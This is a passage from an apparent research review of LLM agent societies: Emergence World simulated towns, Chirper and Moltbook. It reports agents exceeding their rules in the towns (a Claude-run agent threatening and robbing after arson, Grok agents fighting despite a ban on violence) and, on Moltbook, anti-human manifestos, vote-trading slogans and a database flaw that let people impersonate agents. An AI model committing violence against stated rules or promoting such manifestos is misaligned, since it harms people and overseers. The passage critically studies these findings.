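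The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the character's job. Grok's rate in the all-Grok town covers all ten characters, including Flora and Anchor, whose prompts encourage conflict. In the mixed town, Grok ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both towns. The researchers compare models on one character, Kade, whose rate was 3.6% with Grok in the all-Grok town and 0.07% with Claude in the mixed town. The gap suggests that the model matters, but Kade's neighbours differed too.

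One Claude agent, Kade, committed all three violations behind Claude's increase. On Day 10, after Flora had twice burned both Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora and then robbed it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations. Kade robbed only Flora, which fits revenge or an attempt to recover some losses better than it fits the suggestion in the company's post on *Emergence World* that safe agents can "learn" unsafe norms from their peers. An agent that had learned a norm of theft should rob other neighbours too. The episode shows that a model with no violations in a peaceful town can commit some when provoked, which a test of that model among copies of itself would miss.

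Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run, and the researchers suggest restraint among the residents as one possible reason. But by then seven of the ten residents were dead, and Mira, one of the two agents behind most of the town's violations, was gone. Crime could therefore have levelled off without any change in the survivors' norms.

Running the mixed town many times, with models assigned to characters at random, could separate these explanations. If agents copy their neighbours, each model's rate of unprovoked crimes should follow its neighbours' rate. If they only retaliate, that rate should stay the same while their total number of crimes rises and falls with the number of attacks they suffer.

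### One run of each town

Emergence AI ran each version several times but reports the figures from one run of each. It says the general outcomes were consistent, while the numbers varied. The size of that variation matters because the mixed town's results depend so heavily on two agents, Flora and Mira. Without them, another run with the same models could have a crime rate a tenth as high. The researchers make no causal claims about the models and note that they chose cheaper versions over each company's best.

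Emergence AI also designed the agents' incentives, which affects what one can conclude from the violence. In *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, Yetman (2026) concludes that models that became violent despite being told not to might ignore other restrictions too. The agents did break a stated rule, but the prompt that called violence criminal also presented it as a way to meet one of their needs.

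According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the project's makers instead say the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This is doubtful for Grok's agents, who were fighting within hours according to the logs. It is more plausible for the mixed town, where the fires increased over more than a week.

The README for *Emergence World* announces a second season with larger models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4) and another mixed town. In late November 2026, Yetman was still describing only the original five runs. The second season could show whether the stronger models behave differently. But if it again gives each character to one model and reports one run per town, a model's habits will be no easier to tell from a character's.

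## Communities on Chirper and Moltbook

The towns of *Emergence World* had ten residents each, too few to show how a large population divides. Chirper and Moltbook, two public websites for agents, have had tens of thousands of active accounts, and members of the public rather than researchers wrote the agents' instructions. The networks on both sites divide into communities more strongly than randomized networks in which each account keeps the same number of connections (a degree-preserving null model). Members of a community mostly share a language or a subject, and there is little evidence that they favour one another or act against outsiders.

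### How Chirper works

Chirper opened in April 2023 as an imitation of Twitter in which every account was an agent. A person created an agent, called a Chirper, by writing a few lines about its identity, interests and personality, and after that could only watch it. By July the site had more than 45,000 accounts, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). Most of the early agents ran on GPT-3.5.

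*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent took a turn. The software put the relevant parts of the agent's persona and past activity into the prompt, then asked the agent to write a post or choose an action, such as searching for posts on a topic. The software then showed it 20 posts drawn at random from a pool of up to 50: ten that the agent had searched for, ten that mentioned it, ten from accounts it followed, ten popular posts and ten random ones. The agent picked one to three posts and, "acting as the character", liked or disliked each one, followed or unfollowed its author, or mentioned the author in a new post.

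An agent's choices therefore shaped what it saw next. If it searched for cats and followed an account that posted about them, more cat posts would reach its feed.

### Language and subject in the first month

He and colleagues counted every follow, like, dislike or mention as a link, and gave more weight to pairs that engaged more often. In the site's first 28 days, 33,299 agents produced 312,969 engagements. The network had three communities, which closely matched the agents' main languages. The largest had 19,775 agents. Modularity was 0.43, higher than in degree-preserving shuffled networks.

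Search and the feed could produce most of this pattern. An agent with a Japanese persona will probably search for Japanese words, find Japanese posts and follow the accounts that wrote them, whether or not it prefers to interact with other Japanese speakers.

The 17,746 agents that posted mainly in English formed five communities by day 28, and these were again more distinct than in shuffled networks. Members' posts were closer in meaning to their own community's average than to the average of all English-speaking agents, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. Across pairs of agents, the correlation between engagement and difference in content was never stronger than −0.024, or less than 0.1% of the variation. The correlation was bound to be low because almost none of the 157 million possible pairs had ever engaged, but similarity of content still explains very little about who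 engaged with whom.

A dislike also counted the same as a like, so two agents that kept attacking each other's posts would look like close associates.

### A year of following

Later researchers used follows, which are a better sign of lasting interest. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 English-language agents from April 2023 to May 2024. On average, an agent's posts were 1.22 times as similar to those of its own community as to those of random outsiders. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts as random ones. They measured this similarity at the moment of following, so at least some of it came before the link. About 43% of follows were mutual, much as in human networks.

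Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, had GPT-4o mini score each agent's weekly posts from 0 for the most stereotypically masculine language to 100 for the most feminine. In every week of the year, agents followed others with similar scores more than they did in two kinds of shuffled network. Individual agents' scores varied a lot over time, so the pattern did not depend on each agent having a fixed style.

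Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) compared Chirper with Mastodon, a social network of human users, in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*. According to Hashemi and Macy's summary, they compared the form of posts, such as length and emoji use, as well as users' centrality, disclosure of personal information and abuse. These measures can help tell agents from people, but they do not measure whether either population divides into rival groups.

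### Personas, the feed and influence

Personas could explain much of the homophily on Chirper. A persona affects what an agent posts, searches for and reacts to, so two agents with cat-loving personas can become linked even if neither has any preference for the other. Nobody told the agents to seek out similar accounts, as He and colleagues stress, but an instruction to act as a character who loves cats has almost the same effect. Fadaei and colleagues note that the initial prompts assigned a gender, but argue that the prompts alone did not produce the pattern.

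Some evidence suggests that agents influence each other in ways their personas don't explain. Hashemi and Macy found that linked agents became about six times as similar over a year, and that this also happened among 4,805 agents with no written persona. The feed could explain this, because it put posts from followed accounts into an agent's prompt, and language models tend to continue in the style of their prompt. But linked agents might also have become more alike because the whole site was drifting towards one style. Over the same year, the agents' posts became easier for a detector to recognise as machine-written. One way to test this would be to check whether unlinked pairs became more similar at the same rate.

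The balance between choice and influence seems to have changed over time. Fadaei and colleagues found that in the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in gender score reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. The effect then disappeared, and between weeks 17 and 32 agents slightly preferred accounts that differed from them. Influence was clearest between weeks 33 and 48. This may be a natural progression, with agents first choosing similar neighbours and later adapting to them, as people do in some groups. But the site also changed its language models around July 2023, roughly weeks 9 to 14, so the early preference may have been specific to the earlier model.

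Researchers could use Chirper's records to separate agents' preferences from the effect of the feed. Each agent chose from a list of 20 posts, so they could test whether it favoured similar authors among those it was shown. To separate loyalty from interest in a subject, they could then compare how often the agent chose posts on the same subject by authors inside and outside its community.

### Camps of opinion on Chirper

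The closest thing to parties on Chirper was a difference in political language. Hashemi and Macy identified 1,988 agents with a clear leaning, 1,678 of them liberal and 310 conservative. If these agents had followed one another at random, about 26% of follows would have been between liberals and conservatives. The researchers report a cross-group ratio of 0.34. If that is the observed share divided by the expected share, about 9% of follows were between the two groups.

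Although just 9% of follows crossed between the two sides, the paper's assortativity score, which also accounts for how many links each side has, was only 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. Both figures fit if the conservatives, who were 16% of the agents, had about 5% of all link ends. About 10% of follows would then cross by chance. In that case, the two sides would look separate mainly because the conservatives had few links, with little sign that either side avoided the other.

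Agents also disagreed about humans, posting under hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. Hashemi and Macy averaged the stance of each agent's posts about humans, and the averages clustered at the hostile and friendly extremes. The scoring method may explain some of this clustering. An agent with one such post can score only −1, 0 or +1, so the averages of agents who rarely posted about humans would cluster at those values even if the agents held mixed views.

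Much of the division may also have come from the agents' personas. A program that read only an agent's persona predicted its stance on humans almost as well as one that also used its neighbours' posts and opinions, with accuracy scores of 80 and 83 out of 100. However, topics such as #KillAllHumans had little in common with the subjects of the personas. The language model could have drawn them from the many stories about robots that turn on people. In either case, the two hashtags show only a difference of opinion. The two camps would be factions if, for example, agents in one camp defended their own members from criticism or attacked the other camp's posts whatever the subject.

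### Moltbook from its launch to October 2026

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, vote one another's posts up or down, and comment on posts or reply to other comments. Agents can also subscribe to submolts, follow one another and earn "karma" from votes. Every new agent joins five default submolts, including a general one.

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants, and reach the site through an API. Many also do other work for a human owner. Holtz (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that about 9% of messages in the site's first days contained the phrase "my human".

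*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives the best account of Moltbook's size. The site claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only 184,909 posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The active agents produced 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments in 33,324 submolts. About half of the comments were spam aimed at fewer than 1% of the posts, and De Marzo and colleagues excluded those posts from their analysis.

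The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Meta bought the site in March 2026. By October it still received about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. Most of the network studies used data from the launch, when the population was much larger and most accounts were new.

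### Four networks from one site

| Study | Data | Agents in the network | What counts as a link | Links returned | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 5,981 | Reply to a post or comment | 19.7% | 14 communities, modularity 0.30 |
| Hou and Ji | Posts available on 2 February | 17,417 | Reply to a post or comment | Low | More modular than shuffled networks |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 14,067 | Comment on another agent's post | About 1% | 56 communities, modularity 0.30 at a finer resolution |
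| Ting and colleagues | Sample of 3,050 posts | About 380, from the reported density | Interaction in posts and comments | Not reported | Five disconnected parts, modularity 0.35 |

The large gap in reciprocity between Holtz's network and that of Price and colleagues probably arises because Price and colleagues could not collect replies to comments. Holtz's network contains about 6,900 pairs of agents that replied to each other. Only about 8,000 of the 115,031 comments in Holtz's data answered another comment. If most of those 8,000 were replies by agents to comments on their own posts, they could account for most of the mutual pairs.

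The lower figure may be more useful for finding alliances. An author who thanks a commenter returns a link without having sought anyone out, whereas Price and colleagues' measure requires each agent to comment on a post by the other. Such mutual commenting was rare, though their incomplete data may understate it. Neither figure is comparable with the 43% on Chirper, because a follow there lasts until the agent cancels it.

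Holtz's modularity of 0.30 is higher than the value of about 0.20 that the formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives for a random network with the same numbers of agents and links. That comparison doesn't account for how unequal the agents' activity was, but Hou and Ji used a degree-preserving null model that does, and their network was still more modular than the model. The communities are therefore statistically real, but comments often crossed between them. In Price and colleagues' network, 70% of links joined agents in different communities. The finer resolution they chose raises that share, because smaller communities have more links across their borders.

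Clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be linked to each other, depends on how it is averaged. In Holtz's data it was 0.47 when every agent counted equally, but only 0.04 when every pair of links sharing an agent counted equally. The second average gives far more weight to very active agents, whose many contacts were mostly not linked to each other. The first figure could be high because less active agents replied to the same few prominent accounts, which also replied to one another, rather than because agents formed many small circles of friends.

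Hou and Ji found more clustering than in shuffled networks, but fewer linked triads of nearly every type, including closed ones. These results are hard to reconcile because shuffling keeps the total number of links, so links missing from some triads should appear in others. The triad counts came from a random sample of 5,000 agents, and if that sample happened to miss a few very active agents, it would contain too few links of every kind. The clustering result is more reliable because it uses the whole network.

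### Duplicated messages and isolated groups

Early Moltbook data also contain many links that have little to do with conversation. In Holtz's sample, 34% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates, several of them cryptocurrency adverts, made up 16% of messages. A bot that pastes one advert under 1,000 posts can gain links to 1,000 authors. Such bots would help explain why agents replied to nearly 12 others on average, while the median agent replied to one.

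Most accounts did not stay long enough to form a lasting group. Price and colleagues found that 46% of accounts posted or commented only once, and that the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was under three minutes. A network built from 12 days of combined activity can therefore connect agents that were never active at the same time.

The isolated groups in some studies mostly reflect the choice of data. Over 97% of the agents in Holtz's network belonged to one connected whole. Ting and colleagues found five disconnected parts, but their network was a small sample that may be missing the posts and comments that joined them. It also had 366 strongly connected components, which are sets of agents that can all reach one another by following the direction of the links. The network had only about 380 agents, so nearly every agent was a component by itself. A group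 of allies who replied to one another would have appeared as one larger component.

Price and colleagues found much sharper divisions when they linked agents that had posted in the same submolt and left out every submolt with more than 100 members. The remaining 804 agents formed 99 communities with a modularity of 0.90. But 88% of agents had posted in only one submolt, so many of these communities are probably just the members of one small forum.

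### Submolts with their own language

A longer study offers better evidence that submolts became distinct. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed 377,018 posts from 42 submolts over 100 days. They compared the submolts' vocabularies each week and found that the average difference between submolts rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical word use. They also measured each week how similar in meaning the posts within each submolt were. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 submolts, mostly specialised ones, and significantly less alike in eight.

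Li and colleagues found no sign that agents active for at least ten weeks had picked up the local style. Newcomers already tended to fit in, as the similarity between an agent's first post and the submolt it had chosen averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other submolt. Agents whose posts were closer to the local average also remained active slightly longer.

Much of the match between a first post and its submolt could come from their shared subject. A first post in a cybersecurity submolt will probably be about cybersecurity, so it will resemble the other posts there more than posts in a philosophy submolt. Li and colleagues tested whether agents' public profiles could explain the match and found that they accounted for only 5.6% of the variation, but a profile is a poor guide to the subject of a single post. A stronger test would compare two submolts on the same subject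 to see whether newcomers matched the style of the one they joined.

The submolt usdc, named after a digital currency, illustrates the problem. It had the strongest convergence and the largest gap between how well newcomers fit their own forum and how well they fit others. According to Price and colleagues, entries for a programming contest began appearing there around 4 February. Contest entries on one theme will resemble one another even if their authors never read each other's.

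Researchers also disagree about whether these agents remember one another, and an agent needs some record of past dealings to be loyal. Li and colleagues write that the agents do not appear to have an explicit memory of their own history, while De Marzo and colleagues write that the agents draw on context from earlier interactions. Owners configure their agents differently, so each description may be true of some agents. Owners might also tell their agents which submolts to visit and what to write there, in private instructions that neither team could see.

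### Where Moltbook resembles human communities

De Marzo and colleagues compared eight months of Moltbook activity with published results for human sites:

| Pattern | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for comments per post (higher means fewer giant discussions) | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 on Reddit |
| Exponent for subscribers per forum | 2.40 | About 1.86 on Reddit |
| Growth of direct replies with size of discussion | Power of 1.03 | About proportional |
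| Growth of upvotes with size of discussion | Power of 0.79 | About proportional |
| Rate of new comments as a post ages | Falls roughly as 1/age | Similar on Twitter |

On both human and agent sites, most posts receive little attention and a few receive a great deal, and interest fades at about the same pace. The clearest difference is that upvotes rise more slowly with comments on Moltbook. A human discussion with ten times as many comments as another usually has about ten times as many upvotes, while a Moltbook discussion has about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes and argumentative content did not explain the difference, and its cause remains unknown.

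Discussions also stay shallow. In those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three levels and rarely more than seven, and extra comments made a discussion wider rather than deeper. Holtz reports an average depth of 1.07 in the first days, but that figure covers all comments, most of which reply directly to a post. Human discussions on Reddit often reach ten levels or more. Two agents on Moltbook therefore seldom argue with each other for long, and a quarrel between groups would have little room to develop within one discussion.

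The similarities to human sites reveal little about factions. Unequal popularity and fading interest can arise when agents copy what is already popular and can read only a few posts at a time. A site could show the same patterns whether it was divided into hostile parties or had no groups at all.

### Loyalty, exclusion and conflict

Downvotes, which one would expect fighting groups to use against one another's posts, were rare on Moltbook. They made up 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes that De Marzo and colleagues examined, or about 42,000, and only 1.3% of posts with comments had received any. Larger discussions did not attract a larger share of downvotes. Words of disagreement became more common as discussions grew, but words of agreement increased slightly faster. In Ting and colleagues' sample, about 5% of comments were negative in tone.

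This is good evidence against widespread open conflict, but weaker evidence against factions. Language models trained to be agreeable may hardly ever downvote, even against an outsider. A group could also quietly favour its members by upvoting their posts, which would not be visible in the public vote totals.

There is little sign of exclusion either. Li and colleagues found that posts closer to a submolt's average meaning scored only slightly higher, by about 3% for an increase of 0.1 in similarity. Agents with above-average fit stayed active for 3.69 weeks, compared with 3.40 for the rest, a difference of two days. If groups drove out agents that fit poorly, the gap should be larger. The cause of this small gap is also unclear, since an agent may stop posting because its owner has turned it off.

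A small bloc promoting the cryptocurrency Nano comes closer to a faction. Price and colleagues found a cluster of 14 accounts among the 100 best-connected agents in their shared-forum network, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot (XNO is the currency's trading symbol). All 14 advocated Nano, and nearly all were linked to one another. They shared a cause and presumably stood to gain if other agents or their owners bought the currency.

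The 14 accounts' names suggest that people, perhaps a single owner, created them to advertise Nano, so the cause was probably seeded. The links between them show only that they posted in the same few submolts, as any set of Nano advertisers would. Comments would provide a better test. If the accounts were a faction, they should comment on one another's posts more often than on equally recent posts about other currencies in the same submolts, or attack the accounts that promote those currencies. Showing that they were also a coalition would require evidence that their posts drew more attention when the others joined in than when each account advertised alone.

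## Leaders, movements and human influence on Moltbook

Moltbook became famous for reports that its agents had founded a religion, called for the end of humanity and gathered followers. A small share of posts attracted most of the votes, but researchers have found little evidence that this attention made any agent a leader. People could also write posts in an agent's name or tell the agent what to post, so it is often unclear whether an agent started a given movement.

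### Popular posts and popular agents

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and others that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. That figure seems to depend heavily on the data. It implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87, on a scale where 0 means every post gets the same number of votes and a value close to 1 means a single post gets nearly all of them. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.52 and 0.72 for the site's first three weeks, after spam was removed, which means the top tenth took at most 82%. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.78 over 40 days, which means a share of at most 88%. Attention could still have been very unequal under either limit.

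Writing a popular post doesn't make an agent a leader. One of the most popular early posts, with 4,936 upvotes, warned that a program for agents, disguised as a weather tool, was stealing passwords and keys. An agent could upvote that post without noticing who wrote it. Better signs of leadership would be that agents kept returning to the same author, changed what they did because of that author, or could name the author when asked whom to follow.

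Karma scores are a poor guide to influence on Moltbook. The account with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had about 235,000 points but only four posts. The most upvoted post on the site had 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could not have earned that total, and the researchers conclude that the points came from outside normal participation. Karma also had almost no correlation with follower count (0.001). Accounts with more than 1,000 points received comments on 95.8% of their posts, but posts by accounts with negative karma also averaged 63 comments.

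### Tests for lasting influence

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence more directly, using posts and comments from the launch to 8 February. They first asked whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches, for example of ten, and used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Posts with similar meanings are close together in this representation. For each pair of batches they calculated:

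NP = Δ_bottom − Δ_top

Here Δ_top is how much further the agent's next batch is from its most upvoted posts than the current batch is, and Δ_bottom is the same for its least upvoted posts. Suppose an agent's posts on security do well and its poems do badly. If it then writes more about security, Δ_top is negative and Δ_bottom is positive, so net progress (NP) is positive. As a null model, the researchers shuffled the votes among the posts in each batch. The real scores centred on zero and were almost the same as the shuffled ones.

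Agents may not have looked at their votes. Moltbook gives agents a checklist to follow on each visit, and according to Zerhoudi and colleagues it had no step for checking replies to their own posts until about 1 March. More than half of all posts also received no upvotes, so in many batches the choice of "top" and "bottom" posts may have been arbitrary. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) mentions agents shifting their content towards upvoted patterns in its summary of earlier research, so it remains unclear whether agents respond to votes.

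The next test measured whether commenting on a post makes an agent's later posts more like it. Li, Li and Zhou compared the agent's posts before and after each comment, for example 20 on either side, with the post it had commented on. The agent's posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. Because the test requires many posts from each agent, it covers only very active ones. The median agent posted three times in 60 days, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). The test could also miss an agent that followed another's advice but kept writing about the same subject.

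To look for leaders, the researchers built a network of comments and replies for each day and calculated every agent's PageRank, a score that is high for agents who receive attention from others who also receive it. The researchers ranked the agents by score, found the largest gap between consecutive scores and called every agent above it a supernode. There were fewer than ten supernodes on any day, and they changed from day to day. The small number is weak evidence about leadership, because the method produces at least one supernode even in a network without leaders. The turnover is better evidence, though the data cover only 11 days of activity.

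The data may also understate how much attention the most prominent agents received. The most commented-on agent, eudaemon_0, has 4,462 comments in the dataset, about 0.25% of the total. But Chen and colleagues list 112,796 comments on the warning about stolen passwords alone, so most of the comments under the largest posts are probably missing from the network. Many of the missing comments may have been spam, and including them could make an agent look more influential than it was. Two of the ten most commented-on agents, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, look more like bots flooding the site than leaders. They were also the two most active commenters and wrote about 18% of all comments in the dataset.

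Finally, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments. Five of those drew comments that named a user or post, and only one drew valid references, which did not agree with one another. The lack of comments is weak evidence that agents had no shared leaders, because most agents may never have seen the questions and over half of ordinary posts had no comments by mid-February. The invented references are more informative, because agents that shared a well-known leader should have been able to name it.

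### Whether votes, replies and norms work

A leader also needs followers who stay, and a way to organise them. By early March, 92.7% of the agents with at least five recorded actions had been silent for more than two days, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. In 91.4% of discussions, the post's author never commented. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, which suggests automated routines produced them. An author that doesn't return to a discussion has little chance to settle a dispute there or give its supporters a task.

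The researchers also used a program trained on human debates to classify how comments relate to posts. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in only 0.01%. The second figure is so low that the program may have missed polite disagreement. The lack of replies from post authors is better evidence that discussions did little to organise the agents, because it does not depend on interpreting the text.

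Votes did little to punish bad behaviour. The ten accounts with the most content classified as toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Agents did sometimes criticise one another in words. Chen and colleagues report that they used "LinkedIn Molty" as an insult for agents that wrote generic, inauthentic posts. One post, "Moltbook is Broken (And We're Pretending It's Not)", received 728 upvotes and 4,440 comments. Agents can evidently state a norm and shame others for breaking it. Finding out whether the shaming worked would require comparing the insulted agents' posts before and after the insult.

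The people who run Moltbook had more visible influence than any of its agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to trace six changes:

| Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| 31 January: limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February: agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
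| 8 February: limits on new agents | Actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February: ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum | Such posts fell by 83% |
| 25 February: puzzles to verify agents, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March: new checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

The researchers conclude that hard limits work, while soft guidance fails until it becomes a step in the checklist. The last change fits this conclusion poorly, because they attribute the fall in posts to a line telling agents not to post just because some time had passed, which is advice rather than a limit. The same checklist told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. There was also no control group, and posting had surged days earlier, so some of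 the fall may have been the end of that surge. The effect of the limits on new agents is clearer because it was large and appeared in the behaviour the limits restricted.

Unlike the subordinates in *Artificial Leviathan*, agents on Moltbook were free to ignore one another, and they mostly seem to have done so. They were much less free to ignore the site's instructions, which may even explain why the general forum held 63.4% of posts, since every example of how to post used "general" as the destination.

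### The rise and decline of Crustafarianism

The most famous movement on Moltbook was Crustafarianism, a mock religion about lobsters and the shedding of shells. Its imagery came from the name and lobster theme of the agents' software, OpenClaw. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* explains that OpenClaw began as a lobster-themed assistant called Clawdbot and was then renamed Moltbot.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) traced the religion to a post at 20:40 UTC on 29 January: "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." The next day an X user called rk wrote "my ai agent built a religion while i slept", as quoted by ForkLog. The user said they woke up to 43 prophets and that the agent had designed the faith, written its theology and built a website. According to Refresher, the agent also welcomed new members, debated theology and blessed the congregation. The religion had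 five principles, including "memory is sacred" and "the shell is mutable".

Ning Li thinks a person was behind the religion, because the founding account posted at irregular times and the absurd style resembles human creative writing. Neither reason is strong. An agent that spends one night founding a church will post in a burst and then slow down, with or without its owner's help, and language models can easily write absurd scripture. The owner's claim to have been asleep is also hard to check. The founding post appeared just after midday in California but late in the evening in much of Europe, so the claim is more plausible if the owner was in Europe. Even if the owner was asleep, they could have suggested a religion in an earlier instruction.

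The movement's share of content fell quickly, from 0.51% before Moltbook went offline over a security breach at the end of January to 0.18% after the site returned. These figures come from keyword searches, so they include agents that only mentioned the religion, as does the count of Pastafarians in Project Sid. The number of prophets, 43, is a better measure of membership, but an agent needs to write only a few words to take the title.

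The website is the best evidence that the religion led to action. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists it among the things that agents did outside Moltbook. If the owner's account is true, the website shows that at least one agent did more than post. One sign that the other prophets did more than repeat the language would be that agents which accepted "memory is sacred" began to back up their memory files more often. If the believers were a faction, they should also have answered one another's requests for help more often than similar requests from others. The priests in Project Sid had a known order to convert people, whereas the instructions of Crustafarianism's founder and the later conduct of its followers are both unknown.

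### Manifestos against humans

Anti-human manifestos first appeared at 01:01 UTC on 30 January. Their share of posts fell even more sharply, from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. About 97% of this content was in posts rather than replies, so agents were mostly announcing the cause, not discussing it. An uprising would require agents to agree on what to do, and they would have little opportunity to do that without conversation.

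Ning Li argues that the manifestos declined because their human promoters had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown. The same study followed five other popular subjects:

| Subject | Timing of the first account's posts | Times rarer after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2 |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9 |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 |
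| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6 |

All six became rarer, including "my human", a phrase that came from Moltbook's own instructions, so a decline doesn't show that people had been promoting a subject. The novelty may have worn off, or newer agents may have posted about other things. The manifestos declined unusually steeply, though, and the loss of a few determined promoters is a plausible explanation.

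At least one anti-human slogan seems to have had a more practical purpose. The study found 118 identical posts reading "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular timing. The first phrase is an offer to trade votes, and agents who kept that bargain would form a simple coalition. But identical posts are also typical of spam, and the public vote totals do not show whether anyone voted in return.

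### How people could speak as agents

An owner could influence an agent openly by writing its persona or telling it what to post. Owners could also bypass the language model. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a person could post as an agent by sending text to the site with a basic web request. Moltbook had no way to distinguish these posts from ones written by a model.

Wiz found that the code every visitor's browser downloaded contained a key to the site's database, which allowed anyone to read and change every table. An outsider could take over any account, including high-karma accounts and well-known characters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. Outsiders could also edit existing posts. Someone could therefore have posted as a Crustafarian prophet or rewritten a manifesto after it had become popular. Moltbook has since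 fixed the hole. Wiz showed that such tampering was possible but did not show that it explains any particular post. Some viral screenshots were misleading. Ning Li cites an investigation by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's work on the breach, concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", as quoted by Fortune (2026). The ratio of about 88 registered agents to each owner supports his claim about fleets. It does not show how many posts people wrote, because owners can let their agents run unattended.

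Zerhoudi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ownership. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, almost all of them each linked to only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of these X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. One person could have created many of them to verify many agents, so the finding doesn't show that agents rarely shared an owner.

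Four accounts look very much like a bot farm. Ning Li found that EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 32.4% of the comments in an early sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, so there may have been several operators or a script with many templates. If one person ran all four, they were not a coalition of agents with separate interests, though a network analysis could easily make them look like a disciplined faction.

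### Estimates of human and autonomous posting

Ning Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals to check Moltbook, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while an owner may intervene at any time. The study calculated a coefficient of variation for each agent:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

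An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.3. Ning Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

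Regular timing is reasonable evidence of a schedule, but irregular timing is only weak evidence that a person is involved. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would have a CoV of about 0.7 without any human involvement. The shutdown is a bigger problem. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 normal gaps and one 48-hour gap caused by the shutdown, has a CoV of about 1.5 and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation excludes the shutdown. The change to half-hourly checks on 5 February could have a similar effect. An agent that posts every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five days has a CoV of 1.2, even though it followed its instructions throughout.

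Automated accounts can also have highly irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents acted at irregular intervals when comments were included, and took this as a sign of automation because the agents acted in bursts far too fast for a person. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions.

The main check on Ning Li's method was which accounts returned first after Moltbook's shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Ning Li interprets this as owners reconnecting the agents they controlled most closely. But every agent needed new login details, so an agent's early return may only show that its owner was paying attention. Elsewhere, the study says that regular agents resumed before human operators did, which contradicts Ning Li's interpretation. The length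 of the shutdown is also uncertain. The study gives it as 44 hours, but its start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. The data of Li, Li and Zhou also contain 163,976 comments and replies from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

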